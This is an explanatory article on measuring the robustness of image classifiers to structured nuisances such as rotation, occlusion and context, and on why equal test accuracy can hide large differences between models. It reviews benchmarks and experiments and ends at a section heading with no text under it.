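# Test accuracy and robustness to structured nuisances: what held-out accuracy misses and how to summarise robustness

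## What are structured nuisances, and what does test accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it. Researchers train it on many labelled pictures, then judge it by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on pictures they kept out of training. A trained classifier might correctly label a photograph of a coffee mug standing upright on a table. Suppose a second photograph shows the same mug on its side, and a third shows it upright but half hidden behind a cereal box. Most people would immediately recognise a mug in all three, but the classifier's answer may change from one to the next.

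The tilt and the cereal box are structured nuisances, which are changes to the input that follow a describable pattern and leave the correct answer unchanged. *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) uses "nuisance" in much this sense, for any deformation that does not change the image's true label.

Whether a change is a nuisance depends on the task. The tilt is irrelevant to naming the object, but it largely determines where a robot arm will find the handle. *Visual Representations* (2014) makes the general point that a transformation can be a nuisance for one task and informative for another. A transformation can also stop being a nuisance within a single task, as when turning a handwritten 6 upside down changes the right answer to 9. If the cereal box slides far enough to cover the whole mug, the picture no longer supports the label. A nuisance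 therefore leaves the label true only over some range, and whoever designs a test has to find where that range ends.

### Kinds of nuisance

Four families cover most of what people test.

| Kind | What happens to the mug | What fixes one instance | Possible scale of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric: rotation, translation, viewpoint | It lies on its side, sits at the edge of the frame, or appears from above | Angles, offsets, camera position | Degrees away from upright |
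| Occlusion | A box or a hand covers part of it | Position and size of each covering shape | Share of the mug hidden |
| Appearance: light, texture, weather, sensor noise | The room is dim, the glaze is odd, the camera is noisy | Brightness, choice of texture, density of fog, variance of the noise | Often the same number |
| Context | It stands in a bathtub, or holds milk | Choice of background, mixture of liquids | No obvious one |

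Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, sort the same nuisances by the stage at which they affect the image. The environment stage includes weather, light and occluding objects; the sensor stage includes noise, blur and camera pose; and the last stage, which they call rendering, includes compression and stylisation. Their scheme helps estimate how often a nuisance occurs, since time of day, location and camera settings are often recorded.

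Context is the hardest item on the list to classify as a nuisance. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) has a stricter definition, in which a nuisance is a random variable that affects the image but is statistically independent of the label. Backgrounds mostly fail that test, because a mug is more likely to appear in a kitchen. Smaller details can fail it too. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) noticed that the mugs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually contain coffee, so a model that treats coffee as evidence for "mug" is using a real regularity in its data. Even viewpoint may fail, if photographers take some kinds of object from every side and others only from the front. The looser definition is more useful here, because a mug is still a mug when it contains milk instead of coffee.

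### Notation

Let $x$ be an input image, $y$ its correct label and $f(x)$ the label that the model returns. The nuisance parameter $\theta$ is the number, or list of numbers, that specifies one instance of a nuisance, and $T_\theta(x)$ is the image after that instance is applied to $x$. For a three-dimensional rotation, $\theta$ consists of the roll, yaw and pitch angles. For occlusion, Fawzi and Frossard describe each black rectangle by four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners, so $\theta$ has twelve entries when there are three rectangles.

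The nuisance distribution $p(\theta)$ gives the assumed frequency of each value of $\theta$. The evaluator has to choose this distribution because the photographs don't provide it. Fawzi and Frossard, for example, used a probability of occlusion that falls exponentially with the number of covered pixels, and they allow $p$ to depend on the image where that makes sense.

Severity measures how strong an instance is on a stated scale. It is coarser than $\theta$, because different values of $\theta$ can have the same severity. For example, if the scale is the number of pixels covered, two boxes of equal area have equal severity even if one hides the handle and the other hides blank china.

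Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees in its own plane, or pasting a box on it, requires only its pixels. Rotating an object in depth requires more, because a picture of the front of a mug doesn't show the back. For rotation in depth, $T_\theta(x)$ is therefore slightly loose notation for the picture one would get of the same scene with the object turned by $\theta$. Getting that picture requires the scene itself.

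### Three ways of producing test inputs

The easiest way to create test images with structured nuisances is to transform existing images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote programs for 15 corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur and several kinds of noise, each at five levels of severity. They applied all 75 combinations to ImageNet's validation images to create the benchmark ImageNet-C. The tester knows the kind and level of each corruption, and each altered image can be compared with its original and keeps the same label. The control is not quite perfect, because the files are lightly compressed JPEGs and an image with added noise therefore also has slight compression artefacts. The method cannot produce a new pose or shape, and simulated fog only approximates real fog.

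Rendering avoids the first of these limits. The tester starts from a three-dimensional model of the mug and has graphics software draw it at any angle, under any light, behind any obstacle. In 3DB the user picks such "controls" from a menu, combines them, and can apply ImageNet-C's corruptions to the finished picture. Leclerc and colleagues also wrote a control that fills the mug with water, milk and coffee in chosen proportions, which makes context a nuisance with a numerical $\theta$. The main advantage of rendering is that it can isolate a single nuisance. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes a set of rendered objects, each shown upright and rotated, without any background, so that only the rotation can explain a difference in the answers. Half of the study's images came from a search for poses that fooled one network, EfficientNet.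 Poses chosen that way are no longer a sample from any ordinary $p(\theta)$, so the researchers analysed the other half separately.

Leclerc and colleagues tested whether rendered images can stand in for photographs by rebuilding rendered scenes in a real studio. For each object, they took five scenes that their classifier got right and five that it got wrong, and photographed the physical copies. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendered image in 85% of cases. Given the even split, unrelated results would have matched about half the time, so the agreement is good, though it was weaker for metallic objects such as a hammer. The method also requires a good 3D model of everything it tests, which artists or scanners have to make.

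Image generators have recently made it possible to avoid the modelling work. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) attaches small trained add-ons to a text-to-image model, one for each pair of object class and nuisance. Increasing an add-on's weight strengthens the nuisance, for example from light snow to heavy snow, but can also make the object unrecognisable. *CNS-Bench* therefore filters out pictures that no longer show the right class. A filter that also removes difficult but valid pictures makes every classifier look more robust than it is. On hand-labelled pictures, the *CNS-Bench* filter removed 88% of the invalid ones and 12% of the valid ones, while an earlier method removed 90% and 36%.

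The remaining way is to collect photographs and sort them by nuisance. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph household objects at home. Each photograph was randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and the worker turned the object to match an animated box on a phone. They kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. These are real objects in real rooms, and random assignment weakens the usual link between object and setting. But workers matched the rotation only to within about 20 degrees, some objects are harder to pose than others, and the design does not pair a photograph of a tilted mug with one of the same mug upright. Clutter also varies. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original tests for running single-object classifiers on whole scenes, many of which contain several objects.

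Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, instead searched the internet for phrases such as "motorbike+batman" and discarded by hand any picture that was unusual in more than one respect. This comes closer to testing one nuisance at a time, but annotation takes about 15 minutes per image.

Laboratory setups can produce real photographs with exactly known parameters. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) describes a turntable setup with 8 rotation angles, 11 cameras, 5 lighting conditions and 3 focus settings, which gives 1,320 photographs of each object on each background. The objects had to be small enough to fit on the 14-inch turntable.

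### What test accuracy estimates

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, says machine learning depends on one simple trick, splitting data into training data and test data. The resulting test score matters a great deal because, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best score on a relevant benchmark.

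Let $D$ be the distribution from which the images and their labels come. The quantity of interest is the chance of a correct answer on a fresh draw, and test accuracy estimates it from $n$ held-out examples:

$$A(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(x)=y\big],\qquad \hat A(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big].$$

If the test examples are independent draws from $D$, and nobody used them to build or choose $f$, then $\hat A$ lies within $t$ of $A$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ as soon as

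$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2t^2}.$$

(Fawzi and Frossard prove a bound of the same form for their robustness score.) With 50,000 test images and 95% confidence, $t$ is about 0.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any model, however large or opaque, and for images of any size. In practice, the condition about not using the test set is only partly met, because researchers compare many models on the same images and keep the best ones.

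The guarantee covers only the average over one distribution. If one test photograph in a hundred shows its object upside down, a model that fails on all of them can still score 99%. If the rate is one in a thousand, a test set of 50,000 images contains about 50 such photographs, and the same formula gives an uncertainty of 19 percentage points either way for accuracy on that group. If the rate is zero, the test set contains no information about upside-down objects, and a larger one from the same source will not add any.

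In the notation above, let $a(\theta)$ be the accuracy among images with nuisance value $\theta$, and $p_D(\theta)$ the frequency of that value in the test data. Then

$$A(f)=\int a(\theta)\,p_D(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

Every test set therefore already has a nuisance distribution, which nobody chose and which reflects photographers' habits. Few people, for example, would photograph a television while crouched on the floor behind it (*Objaverse*, 2022). Barbu and colleagues add that the big collections draw on pictures people wanted to share online, so they underrepresent odd rotations, occlusion and poor light. A nuisance test replaces $p_D$ with a distribution that the tester chooses. If the tester applies the nuisance to every image, the test also breaks any link between pose and object in the original photographs.

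Drenkow and colleagues separate two situations that are both called distribution shift. In the first, a condition belongs to the distribution but is rare in the training and test data, as snow on street signs may be in photographs from a given city. In the second, the distribution itself changes, as when the sign classifier is moved to a country with other signs and another alphabet. They reserve "robustness" for the first case. In their account, average loss hides failures in rare conditions because the conditions are rare, so a robustness evaluation artificially raises their frequency to expose the failures. Applying this distinction depends on what one takes the distribution $D$ to be, and datasets seldom come with a definition of it.

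### Nuisances and crafted perturbations

Much of the literature on robustness concerns adversarial attacks rather than structured nuisances. An attacker can compute a faint pattern $\delta$ and add it to the pixels of the mug image, changing the model's prediction while the picture looks the same to a person. A model is usually required to satisfy $f(x+\delta)=y$ for every $\delta$ whose size, by some measure of pixel change, stays below a small limit. *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023) uses "adversarial robustness" for resistance to such attacks, and "non-adversarial" or "natural" for changes that arise without anyone trying to fool the model.

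The two kinds of change differ in size and in how many values can be set independently. Tipping the mug changes a large share of the pixels by far more than any such budget allows, and Drenkow and colleagues point out that ordinary salt-and-pepper noise exceeds the budget too. But an attacker can set each pixel separately, which gives 150,528 adjustable values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a rotation has three. A model that resists one kind of change may therefore not resist the other.

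Drenkow and colleagues use intent to separate natural alterations from attacks, and they count an alteration as natural if it arises independently of the model under test. A borderline case is Fawzi and Frossard's algorithm, which searches the space of $\theta$ for probable values at which a particular classifier fails. Its output depends on the model, as an attack does, but each image it finds is an ordinary face with a few black boxes on it. Under the definition used here, these images are still structured nuisances, because the definition depends on the pattern and not on whether someone samples a typical instance of it or searches for the worst one.

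### Accuracy under a nuisance and consistency

Two different questions hide in "does the model withstand rotation?" One is whether it names the rotated mug correctly. The other is whether it gives the rotated mug the same name as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure both. For a given $\theta$,

$$\text{accuracy under the nuisance}=\Pr\big[f(T_\theta(x))=y\big],\qquad \text{consistency}=\Pr\big[f(T_\theta(x))=f(x)\big],$$

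and to cover a whole nuisance one averages over $p(\theta)$.

A model that answers "bucket" to everything is perfectly consistent and useless. The opposite mismatch is easier to overlook. Take 100 photographs, of which a model gets 80 right. After rotation it again gets 80 right, but 20 of its former successes have failed and its 20 former failures have come good. Accuracy has not moved, and consistency is 60%. The two quantities do constrain each other, because a right answer can turn wrong, or a wrong one right, only where the prediction changes:

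$$\big|\Pr[f(T_\theta(x))=y]-\Pr[f(x)=y]\big|\ \le\ 1-\text{consistency}.$$

With 80% test accuracy and 90% consistency, accuracy under the nuisance must lie between 70% and 90%.

Measuring consistency requires no labels. It suits sequences of images that change slightly from one frame to the next, and Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, for this use. Its sequences have more than 30 frames in which, for instance, the image slides sideways one pixel at a time, and the tester counts how often the prediction flips between neighbouring frames. Consistency does require images of the same scene with and without the nuisance. Transformed images, rendered images and turntable photographs come in such pairs. ObjectNet's photographs do not, so they can be used to measure how often a model is right about tilted mugs, but not how often tilting a mug changes the prediction.

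## Why can models with equal test accuracy differ under nuisances?

Suppose that 2% of the images in a test set show heavily occluded objects. Model A labels 95% of the other images correctly and 90% of the occluded ones. Model B manages 96% and 40%. Their test accuracies are almost the same:

$$0.98\times 95\%+0.02\times 90\%=94.90\%,\qquad 0.98\times 96\%+0.02\times 40\%=94.88\%.$$

With 10,000 test images, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points, eleven times the difference between them. Model B gets 100 fewer of the 200 occluded images right than model A, but 98 more of the other 9,800, so their totals differ by two images. In a crowded warehouse where occlusion affects 30% of inputs, model A would score 93.5% and model B 79.2%.

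If a share $q$ of the test images is occluded, a model that is one point more accurate than another on the ordinary images can be $(1-q)/q$ points less accurate on the occluded ones and still have the same test accuracy. When $q$ is 2%, that is 49 points. Even a model with high test accuracy can do badly on occluded images, because all of its errors might fall on them. Its error rate on those images can be as high as its overall error rate divided by $q$, up to 100%. With $q$ at 2%, test accuracy alone guarantees 90% accuracy on the occluded images only if it is at least 99.8%.

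The share of occluded images in ImageNet is probably below 2%. For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical pictures of its class and select which of 16 factors made it different. The annotators marked 219 images as partly blocked by another object and 105 as partly blocked by a person. Together these are at most 0.65% of the set, so a model that lost 50 points of accuracy on all of them would lose only about a third of a point of test accuracy. The count may be somewhat low, since one person judged each image and an occlusion counted only if it set the image apart from the typical ones.

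Among 209 real models, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that those with similar overall accuracy also had very similar accuracy on each factor, unlike A and B. The models also shared weaknesses. For example, one vision transformer with 84% test accuracy made errors on occluded images about twice as often as it did overall. This comparison counted each image only under its main factor, which left 80 images of objects blocked by other objects. Accuracy on 80 images has a standard error of about five points, so modest differences between models could have gone unnoticed, but a gap of 50 points would have been obvious. The arithmetic above shows that equal test accuracy permits pairs as extreme as A and B, but not that ordinary training produces them.

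### Many functions fit the same data

When $p_D(\theta)$, the frequency of a nuisance value in the test data, is close to zero, a model's errors at that value barely affect its test accuracy. Training also does little to correct these errors, because the training data come from the same source and rarely include that value.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similarly good held-out performance. One of its examples is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ for which a person stays infectious. (This $D$ is unrelated to the data distribution.) Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts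 determine only that difference. The values $\beta=0.5$ per day and $D=5$ days fit the early data as well as $\beta=0.4$ and $D=10$, since both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day. But if the epidemic runs its course, the share of people infected at the peak is about 23% with the first pair of values and 40% with the second. In the paper's simulations, some equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the starting guess for $D$ affected which fit was returned.

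In an image classifier, the random seed corresponds to the starting guess. This arbitrary number determines the initial weights, the order of the training images and the random changes made to them. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, varying only the seed and keeping the architecture, data and settings fixed. They also fine-tuned a larger model, Big Transfer (BiT), 30 times from a single pre-trained starting point, varying the seed and the method for setting the new weights. They tested every copy on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C's corruptions at the highest severity. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

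| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 22 times as much under pixelation as on the ordinary test set. A copy one standard deviation above the mean got about 22% right, compared with 17% for a copy one standard deviation below it. For BiT, contrast caused the widest spread. ObjectNet had a smaller effect. Compared with ImageNet images of the same 113 classes, the spread doubled for ResNet-50 and grew fivefold for BiT.

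D'Amour and colleagues saw the same effect when they fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random initialisation. The copies differed more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the unfamiliar camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size alone did not explain the wider spread.

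Some spread between copies is just noise, since a finite test set can make equally good models look unequal. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the noise from real differences by training 1,000 copies of a smaller network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet. Let $e_i$ be the share of copies that get test image $i$ wrong. If a copy's error on one image had no bearing on its errors on others, the variance of test accuracy between copies would be

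$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i).$$

Any variance beyond this amount points to real differences between the copies, and Jordan proves that the excess, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in their accuracy on the underlying distribution. On ImageNet the observed standard deviation was 0.118 points, but the estimated standard deviation due to real differences was only 0.034. That estimate rose to 0.179 points on ObjectNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. Copies that are nearly interchangeable on ordinary photographs therefore differ about five times as much on ObjectNet, though 0.179 points is still small. So far, large effects from changing the seed have appeared mostly under severe corruption.

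D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between a copy's test accuracy and its accuracy on each corruption, with confidence intervals that all included zero. Jordan's result helps explain this, because if differences in test accuracy between copies are mostly luck, they can hardly predict anything. A developer who trains several copies and keeps the one with the best test score therefore learns almost nothing about which copy will classify foggy images best. These correlations are little evidence of whether test accuracy predicts robustness across different architectures, whose accuracies can be tens of points apart.

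A tiny change during training can alter the resulting model. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 early in training. The resulting network disagreed with the one trained without this change on 5.14% of test images, while networks trained with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to the pixels can alter a prediction. Across ten seeds, the gap between the best and worst certified robustness was 83%. The paper contrasts this with an earlier result for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, where the gap across 50 seeds was 0.5%. Fog and rotation are far larger changes than these guarantees cover, so the result supports the general point about seeds but gives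 no estimate for structured nuisances. Repeating the experiment by D'Amour's team would require training the same model dozens of times, which few groups could afford for the largest current systems.

### Failures that every copy shares

Seeds explain only a small part of the failures in the table. The ResNet-50 copies fell by an average of 56 points under pixelation, with a spread of only 2.4 points between them. As D'Amour and colleagues note, changing the seed is a very limited way to explore the models that fit the data. The spread is therefore a lower bound on how much models with equal test accuracy can differ.

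Some shared failures have another cause, which they call structural. A cue may predict the label in the training distribution but be absent in use. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. Those marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may use information absent from the photograph, so the most accurate model on such data has to use them. Every well-trained copy then has the same defect, and choosing models by test accuracy favours it.

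A network may also rely on a cue that it doesn't need. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied simple linear classifiers on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed without using the background. They found that a correlation between background and label skews the training data in two ways, one geometric and one statistical, and that either skew can lead ordinary training to use the background anyway. So a mug classifier that partly relies on kitchens may lose accuracy when the mug stands in a bathtub, even if the mug alone would have been enough to identify it.

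### A test on handwritten digits

Changing the training method can also affect test accuracy and robustness independently. Fawzi and Frossard tested this on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with networks of one and two hidden layers. They used random affine transformations as the nuisance. Each one combines shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting the digit. They measured robustness as the network's average confidence in the correct label over many such transformations.

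Each network was changed in three steps. The first added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to keep the network from fitting its training images too closely. The second shifted 10% of the training images slightly. The third added a spatial transformer, a component that learns to straighten or recentre the input before the rest of the network processes it. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it for the same network.

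| Network | Test error | Robustness, severe | Medium | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1.26% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| + dropout | 0.88% | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| + shifted images | 1.04% | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| + spatial transformer | 0.93% | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.16% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| + dropout | 0.68% | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| + shifted images | 1.09% | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
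| + spatial transformer | 0.79% | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Dropout removed almost a third of the one-layer network's errors but left its robustness nearly unchanged, which makes sense because dropout gives the network no information about what a shifted or slanted digit looks like. Training on shifted images does give it some of that information, and robustness at medium strength rose from 0.77 to 0.85 while test error went up. MNIST's digits are centred and scaled to a common size, so tolerating shifts doesn't improve test accuracy.

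The rise in error from 0.88% to 1.04% is 16 more errors in 10,000 images and could be chance. In the two-layer network, the same step added 41 errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. The best example of similar accuracy with different robustness is the one-layer network with dropout alone compared with the one with all three changes. Their test errors are 0.88% and 0.93%, a difference of five images, but their robustness under severe transformations is 0.31 and 0.52.

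These networks are tiny by current standards, and the task was nearly solved when the experiment was run in 2016, so we can infer little about a modern classifier from the sizes of the effects. The score also measures confidence, so part of a gain could come from higher confidence in answers that were already correct. The experiment still shows that one method can improve test accuracy without improving robustness, and that another can do roughly the reverse. Anyone choosing among the eight networks by test error would have picked the two-layer network with dropout, which is less robust than five of the others at medium strength.

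Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar mismatch on MNIST with random pixel noise, which is not a structured nuisance. For each image, they measured how much noise a network could tolerate before it misclassified more than 2% of the noisy versions. The network with the highest test accuracy (99.03%) tolerated less noise on average than a baseline network with 98.97%.

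Youbi Idrissi and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different amounts of artificial variation in the training images. Randomly changing the colours made the network relatively better on images with unusual colour or brightness, but relatively worse on images with a different pose. Blurring the training images helped with unusual textures but made changes of pose a bigger problem. A training method can therefore move errors from one nuisance to another, and average accuracy shows only the net effect.

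### How test sets come to lack nuisances

Much of the selection happens before anyone builds a dataset. Photographers usually centre the object, clear away clutter and delete pictures that came out too dark. Dataset builders then filter what is left. ImageNet's creators found candidate pictures through image search and kept those in which human workers confirmed the named object. Search results tend to favour typical pictures, and workers are more likely to reject, or disagree about, pictures in which the object is mostly hidden. This filtering is useful because a picture nobody can identify has no reliable label, but it also removes some difficult but valid pictures.

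Finally, the training and test sets usually come from the same collection, so conditions that are rare in one are also rare in the other. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also annotated 12,000 of ImageNet's training images and found 69 (0.6%) partly blocked by objects and 34 (0.3%) by people. The shares in the validation set are close to these, at 0.4% and 0.2%. Few of the images used to train or test the network therefore show occluded objects.

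For one of their MNIST networks, Huang and colleagues removed 90% of the fives from the training and test data, leaving the same gap in both. The network still reached 98.66% test accuracy, but its tolerance to noise was lowest on fives. If they had removed the fives only from the training data, any errors on fives would have counted ten times as much on the full test set.

Pose is harder to judge from these annotations. Annotators ticked it for 39,862 of the 50,000 validation images, but a tick means only that the object's pose or position differs from that in three typical pictures, so a mug turned slightly to the left counts the same as one upside down.

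### Would a larger or more varied test set help?

Collecting more test images from the same source makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't change what it estimates. With a million images, 2% of them occluded, model A would still score about 94.90% and model B about 94.88%. The tester would be more certain that the models have nearly the same average accuracy, but no better able to predict from these scores how each would perform in the warehouse.

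The original 10,000 images are enough to tell the models apart. Of the 200 occluded images, model A gets 180 right and model B gets 80, a gap far beyond sampling error. To show this gap, the tester sorts the images by nuisance and reports accuracy for each group. This requires someone to label the nuisance in every image, as the *ImageNet-X* annotators did, and enough images in each group. A larger test set helps, because a group of 105 images in which people block the object, spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, has only about one image for every ten classes.

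A more varied test set helps more because it changes $p_D(\theta)$ itself. Raising the share of occluded images to 30% widens the accuracy gap between models A and B to more than 14 points. A more varied test set also reveals failures under conditions missing from the old one, as ObjectNet did with unusual rotations.

Accuracy on a test set that includes nuisances is still an average, so models with different strengths can get the same score. For example, on a test set with 70% ordinary images, 15% occluded and 15% dimly lit, model C might score 95%, 90% and 60% on the three groups, and model D 95%, 60% and 90%. Both have a test accuracy of 89.0%, although C is better suited to a cluttered, bright room and D to a tidy, dark one. The tester also chooses the 15% shares, and different shares could put either model ahead.

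Average accuracy also doesn't show which images a model gets right. In the experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, two copies of BiT typically had ObjectNet accuracies within a point of each other, yet gave different labels to 25% of the images. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ImageNet images. A company that retrained its classifier with a new seed might therefore get the same accuracy on both tests but find that the new model labels many images of tilted mugs differently.

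## How much accuracy do models lose to rotation, occlusion and other nuisances?

Measured losses in accuracy range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 70 points. Much of that range comes from differences in severity, since hiding half of every object causes a larger loss than hiding a tenth. The loss also depends on whether the test uses poses and occluders that are common in real images. A reported loss therefore means little without a description of the test.

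### Unusual poses

Abbas and Deny, in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), rendered 17 three-dimensional objects, including a tank and a cannon. They rotated each object around one axis at a time and placed it on three backgrounds, two that suited the object and one plain grey. This gave 27,540 images, or one every two degrees. They kept only objects that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright, so if that network fails at other angles, the likely reason is the pose and not the object.

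In a test of 38 networks, accuracy was between 14.5 and 45.5 points lower on rotated objects than on upright ones, and 29.5 points lower on average. Rotations out of the image plane, which bring another side of the object into view, were slightly harder for most networks than rotations within it. Every network did worst when the object was turned 90 degrees out of the plane.

These averages give equal weight to every angle from 11 to 349 degrees. Few cameras photograph tanks at all these angles equally often, so the 29.5-point loss applies to uniformly drawn poses and is probably well above the loss in ordinary use. Each of the 17 objects accounts for 6% of the images, so a different choice of objects could move the average by a few points.

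When Abbas and Deny rotated an object but left its background upright, most weaker networks did better than when they rotated the whole image, apparently because the upright background still gave useful evidence, but the best networks did worse. The best networks were also the only ones whose accuracy rose when grey replaced the natural backgrounds, which suggests that the mismatch between a tilted object and a level scene was misleading them.

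On real images the loss was much smaller. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 frames from CO3D, a collection of videos that workers filmed while walking around common objects. The networks were on average 5.2 points less accurate on these frames than on photographs of the same ten categories from ImageNetV2, a newer test set in the style of ImageNet that mostly shows usual views. The same networks lost 10.4 points going from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, although nobody had set out to change the pose. Abbas and Deny point out that people who walk around an object don't necessarily film it from every odd angle. Someone circling a chair never sees it upside down. The two image sets also differ in more than viewpoint, so some of the 5.2-point loss may not be due to pose.

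### Comparisons with people

Abbas and Deny judged the gap between networks and human vision by looking at the best network's mistakes, such as labelling a tank rotated 90 degrees as a shield. They acknowledge that some poses give too little information for anyone to identify the object, such as a jeep seen from below, which could be almost any car.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* tested people directly on its own set of rendered objects. The table gives their accuracy for three viewing times.

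| Viewing time | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% |

With unlimited time, people named almost every object, so very few of the images were impossible to recognise. When they saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, their accuracy was 20.4 points lower for unusual poses, a drop within the range that Abbas and Deny found for networks on different images. People's tolerance of odd poses therefore seems to depend on extra processing time. Abbas and Deny cite older experiments that support this, in which the time people needed to recognise a rotated object grew linearly with the angle. An ordinary feed-forward network, by contrast, uses the same amount of computation for every image.

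Observers limited to 40 milliseconds still made different mistakes from the networks. They relied more on the object's structure and less on its details than the networks did, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that the two fail for the same reason.

### Single nuisances in photographs

Rendering isolates the effect of pose, but the images are artificial. OOD-CV includes real test photographs that are each unusual in one respect. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on 8,532 photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and chairs, and it labelled 85.2% of ordinary test photographs correctly. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the unusual part of the test set from 2,632 to 13,762 images and added occlusion. A ResNet-50 scored 83.9% on the ordinary photographs in this version. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell between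 ordinary and unusual photographs.

| Nuisance | OOD-CV | OOD-CV-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Texture | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Pose | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Shape | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Weather | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| Occlusion | not tested | 25.4 |

The ranking changed almost completely between the two versions. Context went from the mildest nuisance to the second most damaging, and weather from the worst to the second mildest. The larger second version therefore contradicts the first version's apparent finding that classifiers barely use context. The architecture and the number of training images were the same, so the most likely cause of the change is the choice of test photographs. "Unusual context" can mean a car on a beach or inside a hot dog bun, and nobody has put the two on a common scale.

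Occlusion has the same problem with severity. Zhao's team pasted cut-out people, animals and plants over the photographs, covering 40–60% of each object and 20–40% of its surroundings. This is heavy occlusion, and there is no way to tell how much snow would be equivalent. The cut-outs' edges and lighting also don't match the scene, which may cause errors that a real obstacle would not. The measured losses from pose changes may be too small. The team used different poses for training and testing, but the network had already been pretrained on more than a million ImageNet images, some of which probably showed poses similar to those in the test.

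The same nuisance can lower scores more in one task than in another. Occlusion cut the standard detection score of Faster R-CNN, which locates objects as well as naming them, from 40.6 to 10.0 out of 100. A network that estimates an object's orientation in space lost 17.2 points on unfamiliar poses, more than twice as many as the classifier. NeMo, which estimates orientation using an explicit three-dimensional model of the object, lost 9.8 points.

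Zhao and colleagues also tried to reduce the losses with AugMix, which blends each training image with distorted copies of itself. In the first version of the benchmark, it raised accuracy by 6.0 points on unusual weather and 5.9 on unusual texture, but accuracy on unusual pose and shape fell by half a point or less. In the second version, accuracy rose by 3.0 points on unusual weather and 1.2 under occlusion, with no gain on unusual texture.

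Changing the architecture can help with one nuisance but not others. In *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification*, Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille (2024) worked with compositional networks, which model where each part of an object should be and can therefore discount covered parts. They describe these networks as robust to occlusion but much weaker on the nuisances in OOD-CV, and had to add a training stage on unlabelled images from the new conditions.

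### Two nuisances at once

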